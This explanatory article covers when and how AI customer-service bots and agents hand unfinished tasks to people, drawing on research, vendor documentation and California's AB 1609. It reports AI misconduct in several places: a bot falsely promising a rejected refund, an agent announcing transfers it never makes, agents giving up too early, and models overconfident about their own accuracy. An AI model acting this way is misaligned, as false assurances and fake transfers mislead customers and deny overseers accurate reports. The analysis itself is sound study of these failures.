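# Escalation from AI agents and chatbots to humans partway through a task

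## What it means for a bot or agent to escalate mid-task

Mid-task escalation is the decision to bring a person into a task that an AI system has already begun, and the process that follows. It happens in customer service, when a chatbot that cannot settle a complaint passes the chat to an employee. It also happens in work that people delegate to AI agents, which are language models with tools for actions such as running code, filling in web forms and sending messages. In both cases, the person takes on an unfinished task, and some of the work already done may be wrong.

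The handoff is the transfer of that unfinished task, with whatever information goes with it. The receiver is whoever takes on the task, and the takeover is the receiver's work from the handoff until they finish the task or return it. *Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) uses nearly the same vocabulary for coding agents that resume each other's interrupted work. Its receivers are AI agents, but people who take over a task also have to work out what the predecessor changed, what it already tried and which of its half-finished work to trust.

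The record is the full log of messages, actions, tool results and errors up to the handoff. The task state, which the receiver has to find out, is what is true at the handoff: what the AI system has done, changed, promised and left open. For example, a hotel might charge a customer $180 twice for one night. The customer contacts the hotel's bot, which confirms the customer's identity and files a refund. The payment system rejects the refund, but the bot tells the customer that the money will arrive in three days. The task state is then a confirmed identity, $180 still owed, no refund on its way and a customer who expects one. An employee who read only the chat messages would miss the payment system's error and think the problem was solved.

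### Approvals, questions and direct routing

The term "escalate" does not yet have a settled meaning. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, calls the passing of work from agents to people "an escalation pattern, not a settled protocol", and other writers use "escalate" for something narrower than a handoff. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), to escalate is to suspend the agent, send a decision to a higher authority and resume when the answer comes back, which is a request for approval. In the hotel case, the bot would ask a manager to allow a $180 refund and would then file it. The manager has to know enough to decide, but the bot remains responsible for finishing the task.

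OpenAI's design for Operator, an early agent that used a web browser on its user's behalf, separated asking the user for approval from having the user do part of the task. *Introducing Operator* lists "user confirmations", which the agent should seek before it submits an order or sends an email, separately from "takeover mode", in which the user types in a password or payment details.

An agent may also need just one fact from a person. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for work shared by people and agents, provides an operation called a "whisper" for this. In its example, a support agent finds that a customer has two active orders but has mentioned cancelling only one. The agent asks a person a question, with possible answers and a default in case nobody replies in time, and then completes the task. The protocol has separate operations for an agent that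 abstains and escalates because it lacks evidence or authority, and for a handoff, which the receiver must accept before the tasks are transferred.

These distinctions affect how to read figures on human involvement. Pan and colleagues studied 86 deployed agent systems and found that 68% run at most ten steps before a person intervenes, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026). Many of these interventions are probably not handoffs. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had its model Claude classify why its coding agent, Claude Code, stopped work in a sample of 500,000 completed turns. The agent was offering a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, clarifying a request in 13% and seeking approval in 11%. In another 12% it was requesting missing credentials or access, and the user might have either supplied them or done the step by hand. Takeovers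 are clearer among 500,000 user interruptions. In 7% the user wanted to take the next step personally, such as testing or deploying the code, and in another 7% the user had received enough help to continue alone. Anthropic's data cover one product, used mostly for software engineering, in late 2025 and early 2026.

A call that goes straight to an employee also differs from a mid-task escalation, even if the same employee takes both kinds of call, because nobody has yet filed or promised anything. In the hotel case, the employee would find two charges of $180 and could refund one without first having to discover a failed refund and a false assurance. The difference is a matter of degree, since a bot that only greets the customer and asks for a booking number leaves the employee very little earlier work to deal with.

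A bot can refer a customer to a person without escalating. *SCOPE* (2026), a method for turning written policies into automatic checks, counts a customer-service reply as an escalation if it transfers the customer to a live employee, opens a ticket for a specialist, announces that an employee will get in touch or links directly to an immediate live chat. A phone number or the address of a general support page does not count, because the customer then has to make contact and probably start again. A feature named "Escalate" may not meet this test. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building bots, the built-in "Escalate" topic by default only shows a message to a customer who asks for a person. For bots made in Copilot Studio, the builder has to add the step that transfers the conversation.

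### The two settings

In customer service, the receiver has usually not seen the conversation. Poser, Singh and Bittner (2021), in *Hybrid Service Recovery*, designed a handoff from chatbot to employee on the basis of earlier research and interviews with people who handle customer inquiries or build chatbots. They name two situations that require one: the bot's attempts to repair a misunderstanding have failed, or company policy reserves the matter for an employee, as it may with reimbursements. Microsoft describes the employee's side briefly. The employee sees an alert, reviews the history and continues the conversation. (Contact centres call their staff agents as well, so the "live agent" of such documentation is a human being.)

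This employee is a new receiver, a person who had no part in the task before the handoff. They may know the refund rules well and be able to use payment tools that the bot cannot. But they know nothing about the customer, the rejected refund or the three-day promise until they learn the facts from the record or from someone's account of it.

In delegated work, the agent stops and its own user takes over. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes an agent that works through public websites on the user's behalf. The agent pauses when it needs information or a confirmation, and can then continue the task. If the website requires a sign-in or a payment, the task stops. The agent can return the page to the user, who may have to complete the last step. The user is a supervisor, someone who was meant to be following the AI system's work before taking over.

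A user who is meant to be supervising an agent may have seen none of its work. Tasks in OpenAI's cloud browser, for example, can continue after the user has left the conversation, so the user may come back to a half-completed form. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that an agent's user has to pursue a goal and oversee the agent at the same time, and that agents produce intermediate steps faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. Even so, a supervisor reliably knows what the task was for, unlike someone brought in only at the escalation.

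The setting does not always determine the type of receiver. If a programmer gives an agent's half-finished code to a colleague, that colleague is a new receiver. In customer service, some employees supervise the AI system. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, covers 1,362 chats in which a worker stepped in unprompted, 4,879 that an algorithm escalated for technical reasons, and 954 that it escalated for emotional reasons. Workers can step in unprompted only if they can see what the AI system is doing.

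### The stages of an escalation

Every escalation starts with a trigger. Microsoft distinguishes explicit triggers, where the bot's builder has decided in advance that a topic needs a person, from implicit ones, where the bot cannot tell what the customer wants or the customer types something like "talk to agent". In delegated work, either the human or the agent can start an escalation. *ProSoftArena* (2026), a test of agents on professional software such as AutoCAD and Photoshop, lets a human expert watch the agent and take control when it makes a serious error. The agent can also request help and specify what it needs. In the hotel case, the rejected refund should have been a trigger, but the bot carried on as though the refund had gone through. Many companies have a reason to keep triggers rare because they judge a bot by its containment rate, the share of conversations that end without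 reaching a person, whether or not the bot solved the problem.

After the trigger, the system has to connect the task to a person. In customer service, this means choosing an employee and keeping the customer connected in the meantime. Twilio's *AI to human handoff* describes a setup in which the bot calls an escalation tool, a routing program selects an employee, and the call or chat stays open throughout. If the system opens a ticket instead, the customer leaves and an employee handles the issue later. When a supervisor is already overseeing the agent, no routing is needed, but the supervisor still has to notice that the agent has stopped.

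A bot has to pass on information along with the task. Service operations researchers call a handoff "cold" if the service process restarts completely with the employee, and "warm" if it continues more smoothly. Available technology can now support warm handoffs. Microsoft's product can pass on the whole conversation and its stored variables, such as the topics the customer raised. Twilio's adds a handoff summary, a short text or form drawn from the record that describes the state of the task. The employee can read it when selecting the incoming task, before accepting it, so some of the information may arrive before the connection. *Customer Service Operations* (2026), citing work from 2023, is therefore out of date about the available technology when it treats warm transfers as something chatbots typically cannot provide.

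Receiving information is not the same as understanding it, and the receiver must find out what has happened before continuing the task, a step called context reconstruction. Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) argue in *Understanding-First AI Engineering* that neither providing an explanation nor the recipient's own confidence is sufficient evidence that the recipient understands it. The employee could receive a complete log of the hotel conversation on time and still miss the one line in which the payment system refused the refund, even though the software reported a successful transfer.

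What the receiver must do to complete a task depends on the state it is in. KC and Budathoki interrupted a coding agent at 181 points and checked the condition of the code it left behind. The problem was still unsolved at 110 of these points. At 61 the agent had already solved it, so the receiver's job was to avoid spoiling the solution, and at 10 the agent had broken something that used to work. In customer service, the receiver must also continue the conversation. In the Alibaba experiment, human workers accounted for an average of 65% of the rounds in chats escalated for technical reasons and 43% in those escalated for emotional ones. To complete the hotel task, the employee must get a refund through the payment system and correct what the bot told the customer about when it will arrive. If the employee does neither, the customer will probably return with the same problem, which companies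 record as a repeat contact.

The task may then go back to the AI system. This was routine in ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the user took control of the browser to log in to a website and then returned it, and the agent tried to continue from where it had stopped. To protect passwords, the system captured no screenshots while the user was in control. This left a gap in the agent's record, and it sometimes had to set up the run again or ask the user to take over a second time. In customer service, the design may rule out an automatic return. Twilio's system marks the conversation as handed off and stops routing new messages to its automated flow, so that the software does not interfere once the employee is active.

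### Situation awareness and the out-of-the-loop problem

Research on automation in aircraft and industry offers two concepts for what receivers lack. One is situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. A receiver in the hotel case has to notice the rejected refund, understand that the bot's promise is therefore false, and foresee that the customer will wait three days for money that is not coming. A person can do the first and fail at the others, for example by seeing an error code without realising that it contradicts the bot's last message.

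The out-of-the-loop problem is that people perform worse when they must take over a task from automation after a period of not doing it themselves. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, attribute it to complacency and declining vigilance in people who now only monitor the system. When the automation behaves unexpectedly, they may struggle to understand it or to take back manual control. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, a study of people in a supervisory task, adds that the systems they monitor very rarely fail, so the few interventions they must make are critical. Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to AI agents and cite evidence that programmers who oversee coding agents grow distant from the code they are supposed to review.

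Drivers who take over from an automated car are a familiar example, and they also have a short time budget, the time between the request to take over and the moment they must act. An employee with a disputed hotel charge can usually read for a minute first, although the customer is waiting. The theory also fits supervisors better than new receivers. A supervisor may have followed the task and then lost track of it, whereas a new receiver never had that awareness and has not been lulled by watching the bot succeed. One part of the problem, the loss of skill, could still affect new receivers if bots take over the simple cases on which employees used to practise.

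## How the system decides to bring in a person

An escalation can start when the customer asks for a person, a fixed rule applies, a separate program predicts that the conversation is failing, or the language model running the conversation calls a transfer tool. These four triggers rely on different information, so they miss different cases. All four could miss the hotel bot that promised a refund the payment system had already rejected.

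### Requests and fixed rules

A customer's request is the most obvious trigger, but it depends on the customer knowing that something is wrong. The hotel customer has no reason to ask for a person until the three days have passed and the money has not arrived. Other customers give up without asking.

A customer may also ask for a person before the bot has tried a fix that would have worked, which gives designers a reason to let the bot resist the request. *XYEval* (2026) includes a conversation in which a simulated phone customer, unable to send picture messages, says that a human agent would solve the problem. The AI agent has the customer check more settings first, and transfers them only after these steps fail and the customer demands a person again. Whether the agent is being diligent or obstructive depends on whether a request alone should trigger a transfer, which the law may decide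 in some cases.

A fixed rule might escalate every refund above $500, every report of an injury, or every conversation in which the bot has twice failed to understand the customer. Such rules are predictable, and they suit decisions that a company wants a person to make no matter how well the bot performs. But they miss problems their author did not foresee. None of these rules would escalate the hotel refund, because it is only $180, the bot is allowed to handle refunds, and it understood every message. A rule that escalated every payment system error would work, but only if its author had anticipated such errors.

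Rules based on topic also escalate many cases that the bot could have finished. *Divergent Paths* (2026) tested three models on 200 preselected customer-service tasks, running each model 50 times on each task. Depending on the model, between 94 and 123 of the tasks had both successful and failed runs. A rule based only on the type of task can't separate the successful runs from the failed ones.

### Handoff prediction in 2020

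Before language models could run whole conversations, researchers treated escalation as a labelling problem. *Time to Transfer* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2020) called it machine-human chatting handoff. Their program labels every message in a chat, whether from the customer or the bot, as "normal" or "transferable", where "transferable" means a person should take over at that point.

To train and test it, five experts labelled 7,500 chats from Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. They marked a message as transferable if the customer asked for a person, received an unsatisfactory answer or expressed negative emotion. They could also mark a message that repeated an earlier one. More than nine in ten of the chats contained at least one transferable message, so the data are of little use for estimating false alarms in a service where most chats go well.

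The program's inputs include the words of each message, their order and parts of speech, how rare they are, who wrote the message and a score for its emotional tone. Long messages and rare words serve as signs that the bot may have difficulty understanding a question or the customer may have difficulty understanding an answer. The program also compares each message with all the earlier ones, because a customer who repeats a question has probably not had an answer.

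The comparison with earlier messages improved performance more than the emotion score did. Liu and colleagues measured performance with the F1 score, which falls when a program flags the wrong messages or misses the right ones. On chats about clothing, the full program scored 67.2 out of 100, against 61.8 for the best competing method. It scored 66.1 without the emotion score and 63.7 without the comparison.

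F1 treats a transfer one turn too early as a complete error, although it would do the customer little harm. Liu and colleagues therefore devised a more forgiving score, Golden Transfer within Tolerance. In its basic form, a predicted transfer that is Δ turns away from the nearest correct one scores

exp(−Δ² / 2T²)

where T is a tolerance of one, two or three turns. If the correct transfer is at the sixth turn and the program predicts the fifth, it scores 0.61, 0.88 or 0.95, depending on T, while F1 gives it 0. A chat that needs no transfer scores 1 if the program predicts none and 0 if it predicts any.

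Another setting, λ, scores early and late transfers differently. With λ at 0.5 and T at 1, a transfer one turn early scores 0.72 and a transfer one turn late scores 0.37. That would suit a company more worried about customers' patience than about employees' time. A negative λ has the opposite effect.

The score averages only over the transfers the program predicts, so it doesn't penalize the program for missing correct ones. In one example from the paper, the experts marked messages 7, 9 and 12, and in message 12 the customer asked whether any human was there. A program that flagged only message 12 would get full marks, even though it waited for the customer to ask.

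How long the system waits to transfer a customer may matter a good deal. In *A Role-Selected Sharing Network for Joint Machine-Human Chatting Handoff*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2021) trained a program to predict both transfers and customer satisfaction. They found that satisfaction tended to be lower when messages that warranted a transfer came late in a chat. This doesn't prove that earlier transfers would have made customers happier, since people whose problem is still unsolved at the end are likely to give poor ratings anyway.

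Both programs had access only to the messages. In the hotel chat, the customer is calm, the bot's answers are relevant, and neither the customer nor the bot repeats anything, so every message would probably look normal. The sign of failure is in the payment system's reply, which the programs couldn't see.

### Alibaba's two monitors

Some systems still use separate monitoring programs, now alongside language models that run the conversation. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* describes two that Alibaba used in its 2024 experiment (Online Appendix B). "Intention Monitoring", the basis for technical escalations, checks whether the customer has moved on to a problem outside the standard issues the AI system may handle. "Sentiment Monitoring", the basis for emotional escalations, looks for wording that suggests frustration or other negative emotions. When either program detects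 a raised risk of failure, the system transfers control to the worker supervising the chat, who has to finish it.

In the researchers' sample of 11,069 chats, the AI system completed 35% alone, and technical escalations were about five times as common as emotional ones. Workers who stepped in before either monitor reacted often did so because they noticed early signs of frustration or technical trouble.

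The technical monitor tended to escalate early in a chat. The emotional monitor tended to escalate late, after the customer's messages had become markedly more negative and when human workers were less successful at repairing the conversation. This delay is a basic limitation of using anger as a trigger, since customers usually have to be disappointed before they become angry.

The appendix gives no thresholds or error rates for either monitor, so it is hard to know how many escalations the monitors missed. Customers rated chats that were not escalated lower than similar chats with human workers, but they did not come back with the same problem more often. The lower ratings may therefore reflect the AI system's manner more than unsolved problems.

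One chat in the paper resembles the hotel case. A customer who had paid 653 was refunded only 598. The AI system answered that the refund had gone through and there was no issue. The customer kept asking about the money, and the worker who took over found a service fee that still had to be refunded. That customer could see the shortfall, but the hotel customer will see nothing wrong for three days. The subject of the hotel conversation also never changes, so neither monitor would have much to detect.

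### Leaving the decision to the model

In many systems from 2025 and 2026, the language model itself decides when to bring in a person. Developers give it a transfer tool alongside its tools for bookings and refunds, with a written policy on when to use each. Low confidence can also trigger the transfer, as in the customer support system that Gupta, Rossell and colleagues (2026) describe in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*.

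*Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reports good results for a language-model agent that questions distressed customers and routes them to the right place. More than 90% of its handoffs were correct, and it made more than 90% of the handoffs it should have. These figures are well above those of 2020, but the tasks differ. A routing agent only has to find out where a customer belongs, and it leaves the receiver with little unfinished work.

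A model with tools has an advantage over a program that monitors only messages, because it also receives the tool results, such as the rejection of the hotel refund. But a model that misreads its own situation will also misjudge whether it needs help. The hotel bot received the rejection and still promised the refund.

Tests have found that models ask for help too rarely in one setting and give up too soon in another. In a small trial in *ProSoftArena*, agents using the programming editor VSCode could ask a human expert to perform a step, then resume the task themselves. GPT-5 solved 26.7% of the harder tasks alone. When it could ask for help, it did so 0.3 times per task on average and solved 33.3%. When an expert watched and could take control at any time, the success rate rose to 73.3%. On the easier tasks, GPT-5 never asked for help, although it failed 44% of them. GPT-5 dates from 2025,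 and stronger models may ask more often.

Agents can also make the opposite mistake and give up too early. *Think Before You Act* (2026) reports that this is the main failure in the Telecom part of τ²-bench, a test in which an agent guides a simulated customer through repairs to a phone connection. The paper proposes a check on the agent's decision to transfer the customer to a human.

Before the system is deployed, a language model turns the company's policy into a checklist of steps for each type of problem. When the agent is about to transfer the customer or tell them nothing more can be done, a second model estimates which problem the customer has and which steps the agent has dealt with. If the problem persists and a required step is still open, the system discards the transfer and sends the agent a list of what remains. The agent can revise its decision once, and its next message goes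 through without another check. A possibility that nobody has discussed counts as open, so the agent must ask whether the customer is travelling before it can rule out a roaming problem.

All eight models tested on Telecom improved with these checks. The share of tasks solved in all three attempts rose by an average of 16.9 percentage points, and for Claude Opus 4.6 it rose from 39.5% to 80.7%. The system also checked other actions, such as changes to the customer's account, so the transfer check may account for only part of the improvement.

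The researchers switched the transfer check off for a set of airline tasks after it objected, in preliminary tests, to 26% of the transfers in conversations that the agents had otherwise handled correctly. Policy forbids many airline requests, so a transfer or refusal can be the right way to end the conversation. A company that installs such a check to stop its bot from giving up risks preventing customers who need a person from reaching one.

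### How benchmarks score a transfer

Developers often compare agents on *τ-bench* (2024), in which an agent deals with simulated customers of an airline or an online shop. According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), the agent succeeds if the database ends up in the expected state, for example with the right flight changed. Some tasks also require the agent to give the customer certain information.

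This method can't reliably distinguish a good transfer from a bad one. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks, because those tasks required no change to the database. An agent that transferred every customer immediately would probably do about as well. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) notes that many tasks in the successor benchmark, τ²-bench, require the agent to refuse a request. On such a task, a clear refusal and a needless transfer can leave the database in the same state.

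The newer benchmark, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), has more ways of scoring. A task can require the agent to have taken a particular action or the conversation to meet a condition written in ordinary language. The Telecom tasks use only the final state, such as whether the customer's phone has service. An agent therefore fails if it transfers a customer whose phone it could have fixed, so these tasks expose agents that give up early.

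Other researchers have used language models to judge whether the transfer itself was necessary. In *MM-tau-p²* (2026), the judge was supposed to accept a transfer only if the customer needed something outside the agent's control, not if the agent had merely failed to find a solution. The researchers found it hard to define a necessary transfer, and the judge accepted cases in which the agent had tried several steps and run out of ideas. An employee would probably accept those cases too, since the customer still needs help.

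An agent can also announce a transfer that never happens. The grading instructions in *MemComposer* (2026) count a transfer as correct only if the agent both calls the transfer tool and tells the customer, and they have a separate category for fake transfers. After a fake transfer, a real customer would wait endlessly, even though the conversation seems to have ended properly.

The simulated customer can also distort the measurement. *EVA-Bench* (2026), which tests voice agents, scripts some callers to refuse a transfer and others to accept. Those who accept must stay on the line until the agent says it is connecting them. If a caller hung up as soon as the agent offered a transfer, a competent agent could appear to have failed to complete it.

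There are few figures on how often agents wrongly transfer conversations to a person. In *τ-Emotion-Bench* (Singh, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026), a language model classified the faults in 6,961 failed conversations with simulated customers who were angry, anxious or otherwise emotional. "Wrong Transfer", meaning a transfer to a person without cause, shares a category with policy breaches, needless friction and emotional neglect. That category made up 4–10% of faults, depending on the industry, so unjustified transfers alone made up less. Most faults came from misunderstood requests and from wrong, missing or badly ordered actions. The classification has no separate entry for transfers that the agent should have made but didn't. Six of the eight models were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

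### A cost rule for escalating

Every trigger must determine whether to let the bot continue or bring in a person now. A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows what that decision depends on.

If the system escalates now, the employee spends H minutes on context reconstruction and W minutes on the work itself, a total of H + W. If the bot continues, it may succeed, which costs nothing further. With probability f it fails and the employee has to take over after all. By then there is more to reconstruct, so this step takes H′ minutes. The work still takes W minutes, and the customer has lost another D minutes. The expected cost of continuing is f(H′ + W + D), and continuing pays only if

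f < (H + W) / (H′ + W + D).

If H is 2 minutes, W is 6, H′ is 4 and D is 5, escalating now takes 8 minutes and a failed attempt takes 15. The bot should therefore continue only if f is below 8/15, or about 53%, which means it should sometimes try even when it is slightly more likely to fail than to succeed.

This assumes that someone notices every failure. Suppose that continuing also carries a 5% chance of an unnoticed wrong answer, such as the hotel bot's false promise, that later takes 60 minutes to sort out. That adds an average of 3 minutes to the time for continuing, so 15f + 3 must be less than 8, and the limit on f falls to 1/3.

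| Assumption | The bot should continue only if f is below |
|---|---|
| Original figures | 8/15 (53%) |
| The work takes 20 minutes instead of 6 | 22/29 (76%) |
| The company ignores the customer's lost time | 8/10 (80%) |
| 5% chance of an unnoticed error costing 60 minutes | 1/3 (33%) |
| 10% chance of such an error | 2/15 (13%) |

If the chance of an unnoticed error rises above about 13%, the system should escalate immediately, however small f is. The table also shows that a company that counts only its employees' minutes would let the bot continue until failure was 80% likely. Pressure to raise the containment rate would also delay escalation.

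This simplified rule gives a customer's minute the same weight as an employee's, leaves out the time spent waiting for an employee and assumes that the employee always succeeds. It also describes a single decision, whereas a real system can reconsider after every turn.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a closely related rule. An AI system should escalate when its estimated chance of being right is below 1 − (cost of human labour ÷ cost of an error). If an error costs four times as much as the labour, the system should act only when it is at least 75% sure. In the first hotel calculation, the two costs are 8 and 15 minutes, so the bot needs a 7/15 chance of success, the same limit as before.

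### Whether models can estimate their chance of failure

The rule depends on an accurate estimate of f. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel or a lender would approve a loan. After each prediction, the model either acted on it or escalated to a person. The researchers inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. The models were overconfident in 66% of 304 combinations of model and type of case. Their implied accuracy averaged between 76% and 97%, depending on the model, while their actual accuracy was between 75% and 80%.

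The models also differed in how much risk they accepted when told how reliable a prediction was likely to be. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when accuracy was about 53%, and the smaller GPT-5-nano did so at 91%. Neither size nor model family predicted these differences. A company that switches models may therefore change its escalation rate without changing its policy.

In the hotel example, if the correct limit on f is 1/3 and an overconfident bot underestimates f by 20 percentage points, it will continue until the true chance of failure is 8/15, which cancels out the whole allowance for unnoticed errors. At that point continuing takes 11 minutes on average, against 8 for escalating.

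Applying the rule is easier for models than estimating f. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told GPT-5-mini that an error was four times as bad as an escalation and let it reason longer, its share of correct choices rose from 64.7% to 87.1%. They also trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on worked examples of weighing errors against escalations. It then chose correctly almost every time, even on a type of prediction it hadn't been trained on, as long as the prompt included the accuracy figure. Without that figure, the model made one up, and its score fell to about 84%.

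These were single decisions. In a longer task, the chance of failure changes as the work proceeds, and evidence about it accumulates. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) tested a system in which a weaker model can escalate to a stronger one. A confidence estimate built up over the whole run became better at separating successes from failures as the run went on, while the model's confidence at any one moment did not improve steadily. Waiting therefore improves the estimate of f, a benefit the cost rule leaves out, but it also gives the receiver more to reconstruct.

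More seriously, the same study found that as the proportion of confidently wrong answers grew, the system became less accurate and also escalated less. Someone who saw only the falling escalation rate could mistake it for an improvement.

For some failures, the system does not need to estimate f. Alongside its transfer check, *Think Before You Act* uses ordinary code to verify facts already in the tool records, such as dates and amounts, before the agent changes anything. The hotel could check what its bot tells customers in the same way. Before the bot promised a refund, a few lines of code could check whether the payment system had accepted it and, if not, call an employee.

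## Connecting to a person: queues, waiting and legal duties

After deciding to escalate, the system has to find an employee, tell them which conversation to open and keep the customer from leaving in the meantime. A customer who gives up in the queue never reaches an employee, yet the containment rate counts that customer as a success.

### From the transfer tool to an employee

Twilio, which sells contact-centre software, documents these steps in enough detail to serve as an example. Its guides explain how to build a handoff but give no evidence of how well it works.

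In Twilio's *Escalate to a human agent*, the language model calls a transfer tool and states in ordinary words why the conversation needs a person. The tool collects an identifier for the conversation, another for the customer's profile, and any labels the developer has added, such as a department and a priority. On a phone call, the system waits until the bot has finished its last reply, then sends the call and this data to a routing program. In a text chat, the routing program uses the conversation identifier to attach itself to the existing thread, so the employee joins the chat the customer already has open.

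The package mostly points to information stored elsewhere. For the hotel customer, it might contain two identifiers, the label "support", and the reason "customer disputes a refund". It would include the payment system's rejection only if the model put it in the reason or the developer had arranged to add it. The employee sees a summary only if the company has switched on a feature that Twilio lists as optional and in beta.

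The labels determine who gets the task. In Twilio's sample code, they are the same for every conversation, with the department set to "support" and the priority to "normal". A company that copied the code unchanged would send conversations about rejected refunds to the same queue as those about forgotten passwords.

Twilio's *Lifecycle of a Task* explains how the routing program chooses an employee. The program goes down a list of filters and uses the first one that matches the task's labels. That filter leads to a queue, which consists of all employees with a particular skill. The program offers the task to one of them, rotating among those who are available and have room for another call or chat. If the employee rejects the offer or lets it lapse, the program tries someone else.

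A filter can start with a few people and then widen the search. In Twilio's example, the program tries two preferred employees for 15 seconds, then anyone in the support queue for another 15. A company could use this to send returning customers to the employee who helped them last time, who would have less to reconstruct. The customer has to wait during the first attempt, however, and in the simplified example every support task waits those 15 seconds, even if it has no preferred employee.

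When nobody is free, a task by default waits at each step until the program finds a match or the time runs out, though companies can use Twilio's *Skipping based on Worker availability* to make it move on sooner. If nobody has accepted the task by the end of the last step, the system removes it. According to Twilio's *Setting Up Alerts When Tasks Are Queued with No Workers Available*, there is no built-in alert for this, so a company that wants one has to write its own. Without an alert, a bot could announce a transfer and the task could disappear without any supervisor noticing, which would leave the customer no better off than after a fake transfer. A safer design would check that someone is on duty before the bot mentions a transfer, and otherwise offer a callback or open a ticket.

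### Telling the customer how long it will take

Twilio's *Integrate the Mindful platform With Flex*, a guide to adding callbacks, says that Twilio's statistics do not include a true estimate of waiting time. Its example instead uses the average time that tasks waited for acceptance over the previous five minutes, and offers a callback if this average exceeds two minutes. The guide also advises companies to cap the waiting time they quote, for example by saying "more than 10 minutes".

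This average is probably too low at the start of a rush, because customers still waiting have no acceptance time yet. If ten customers got through after a minute each and thirty more are still in the queue, the estimate is one minute.

A callback saves the customer from waiting in the queue, but leaves a gap between the bot's work and the employee's. In Twilio's example, the system sends the customer's phone number to the callback service, and the number comes back with the returned call. That is enough for an ordinary call, but after a bot conversation the company would also have to keep the conversation's identifier so that the employee knows why they are calling. Twilio notes that fewer customers accept a callback once they are in the queue than before they enter it.

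For customers who stay, the system can fill the time or explain the delay. In a laboratory study with 28 participants, *Tell Me More* (2020) compared a plain handover from chatbot to employee with two versions that used time-fillers and information about the wait and the queue. Participants reported how they experienced the wait, the quality of the service and their mood. The researchers concluded that companies should be as open as possible about waiting time and queue status, and that time-fillers might improve satisfaction further.

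This is weak evidence for a contact centre because the sample was small and the results are self-reported. People in an experiment are also less likely to stop waiting than customers with other things to do, so a company can't use the study to estimate how many more customers would stay in a real queue.

Many customers say they would rather wait for a person than use a bot, but not for long. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026), an analysis of a bill on customer service, quotes a survey of 594 consumers by Ori Faran's company. In it, 81% said they would rather wait a minute or more for a person than deal with an AI assistant immediately. Of that group, 12% would wait more than five minutes and another 16% would wait 11 minutes or more, which together is about 23% of everyone surveyed. People may behave differently in an actual queue, especially when money is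 at stake.

### How the containment rate counts customers who give up

The table shows how many of 100 invented conversations with a bot count as contained, and how many of the customers return with the same problem within a week.

| What happened | Conversations | Counted as contained | Customers who return |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bot solved the problem | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| The bot wrongly said the problem was solved | 10 | 10 | 9 |
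| The customer gave up on the bot | 12 | 12 | 5 |
| The customer gave up while waiting for an employee | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| An employee took over and solved the problem | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| An employee took over but did not solve the problem | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 22 |

The containment rate is 80%, although the bot solved only 50 of the problems. The rate can also fall when the service improves. It would drop to 72% if the company hired enough staff to reach the eight customers who gave up in the queue, and rise to 100% if the company abolished transfers.

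Counting completed transfers shows how many customers give up in the queue. The system tried to transfer 28 customers and connected 20 (71%), while the other eight (29%) gave up waiting. Neither figure includes the 12 customers who gave up on the bot without asking for a person. In the logs, a customer who leaves without saying anything because the bot failed may look the same as one who leaves satisfied.

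Tracking repeat contact catches more of these failures. Of the 80 customers in contained conversations, 20 came back. Another ten still had a problem but did not return, perhaps because they accepted the loss or switched to another company. A company that looked only for customers who returned within 24 hours would record the false promise to the hotel customer as a success, because that customer expects the refund in three days. The system also has to recognise when a customer who first used the chat later phones about the same problem.

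A company cannot tell from satisfaction ratings alone whether a problem was solved, since lower ratings in the Alibaba experiment did not come with more repeat contact. If the outcome is recorded in a database, the company can check it directly. The hotel, for example, could look up whether each refund its bot promised had gone through.

The vendor's pricing can make the problem worse or better. Some vendors charge for each resolved conversation. Suppose the price is $1. If the contract counts every contained conversation as resolved, the vendor earns $80 in the example above, including $30 for problems the bot left unsolved. If the contract excludes customers who return within a week, the vendor earns $60. A vendor that charged for every conversation would earn the same whether or not the bot transferred anyone. Charging by resolution rewards the vendor for solving more problems, but if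 the contract defines resolution loosely, it also rewards the vendor for making employees hard to reach.

### California's AB 1609

Under California's AB 1609, large companies may not leave customers' access to a person entirely to such incentives. The governor approved the law on 28 September 2026, and it applies from 1 January 2027, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026).

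The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), applies to businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally and protects people whose account address is in California. It covers goods and paid services, but not services that offer a free option with a chance to pay for more later. A covered business may not present its chatbot as a human, and must disclose that it is a bot if a reasonable person would probably be misled.

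During regular business hours, customers must be able to ask for an employee on every platform where the business provides customer service. A menu option or a commonly understood phrase is enough. The business must then make a good faith effort to do one of two things:

- connect the customer to an employee within 15 minutes of the request
- give the customer a specific appointment, within one business day, at which an employee will call or connect with them.

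Because the law lets a business offer an appointment instead, a business could comply without ever connecting a customer within 15 minutes. Someone who asked on a Friday afternoon might have to wait until Monday. Pharmacies have a separate option of returning a phone call within one business hour.

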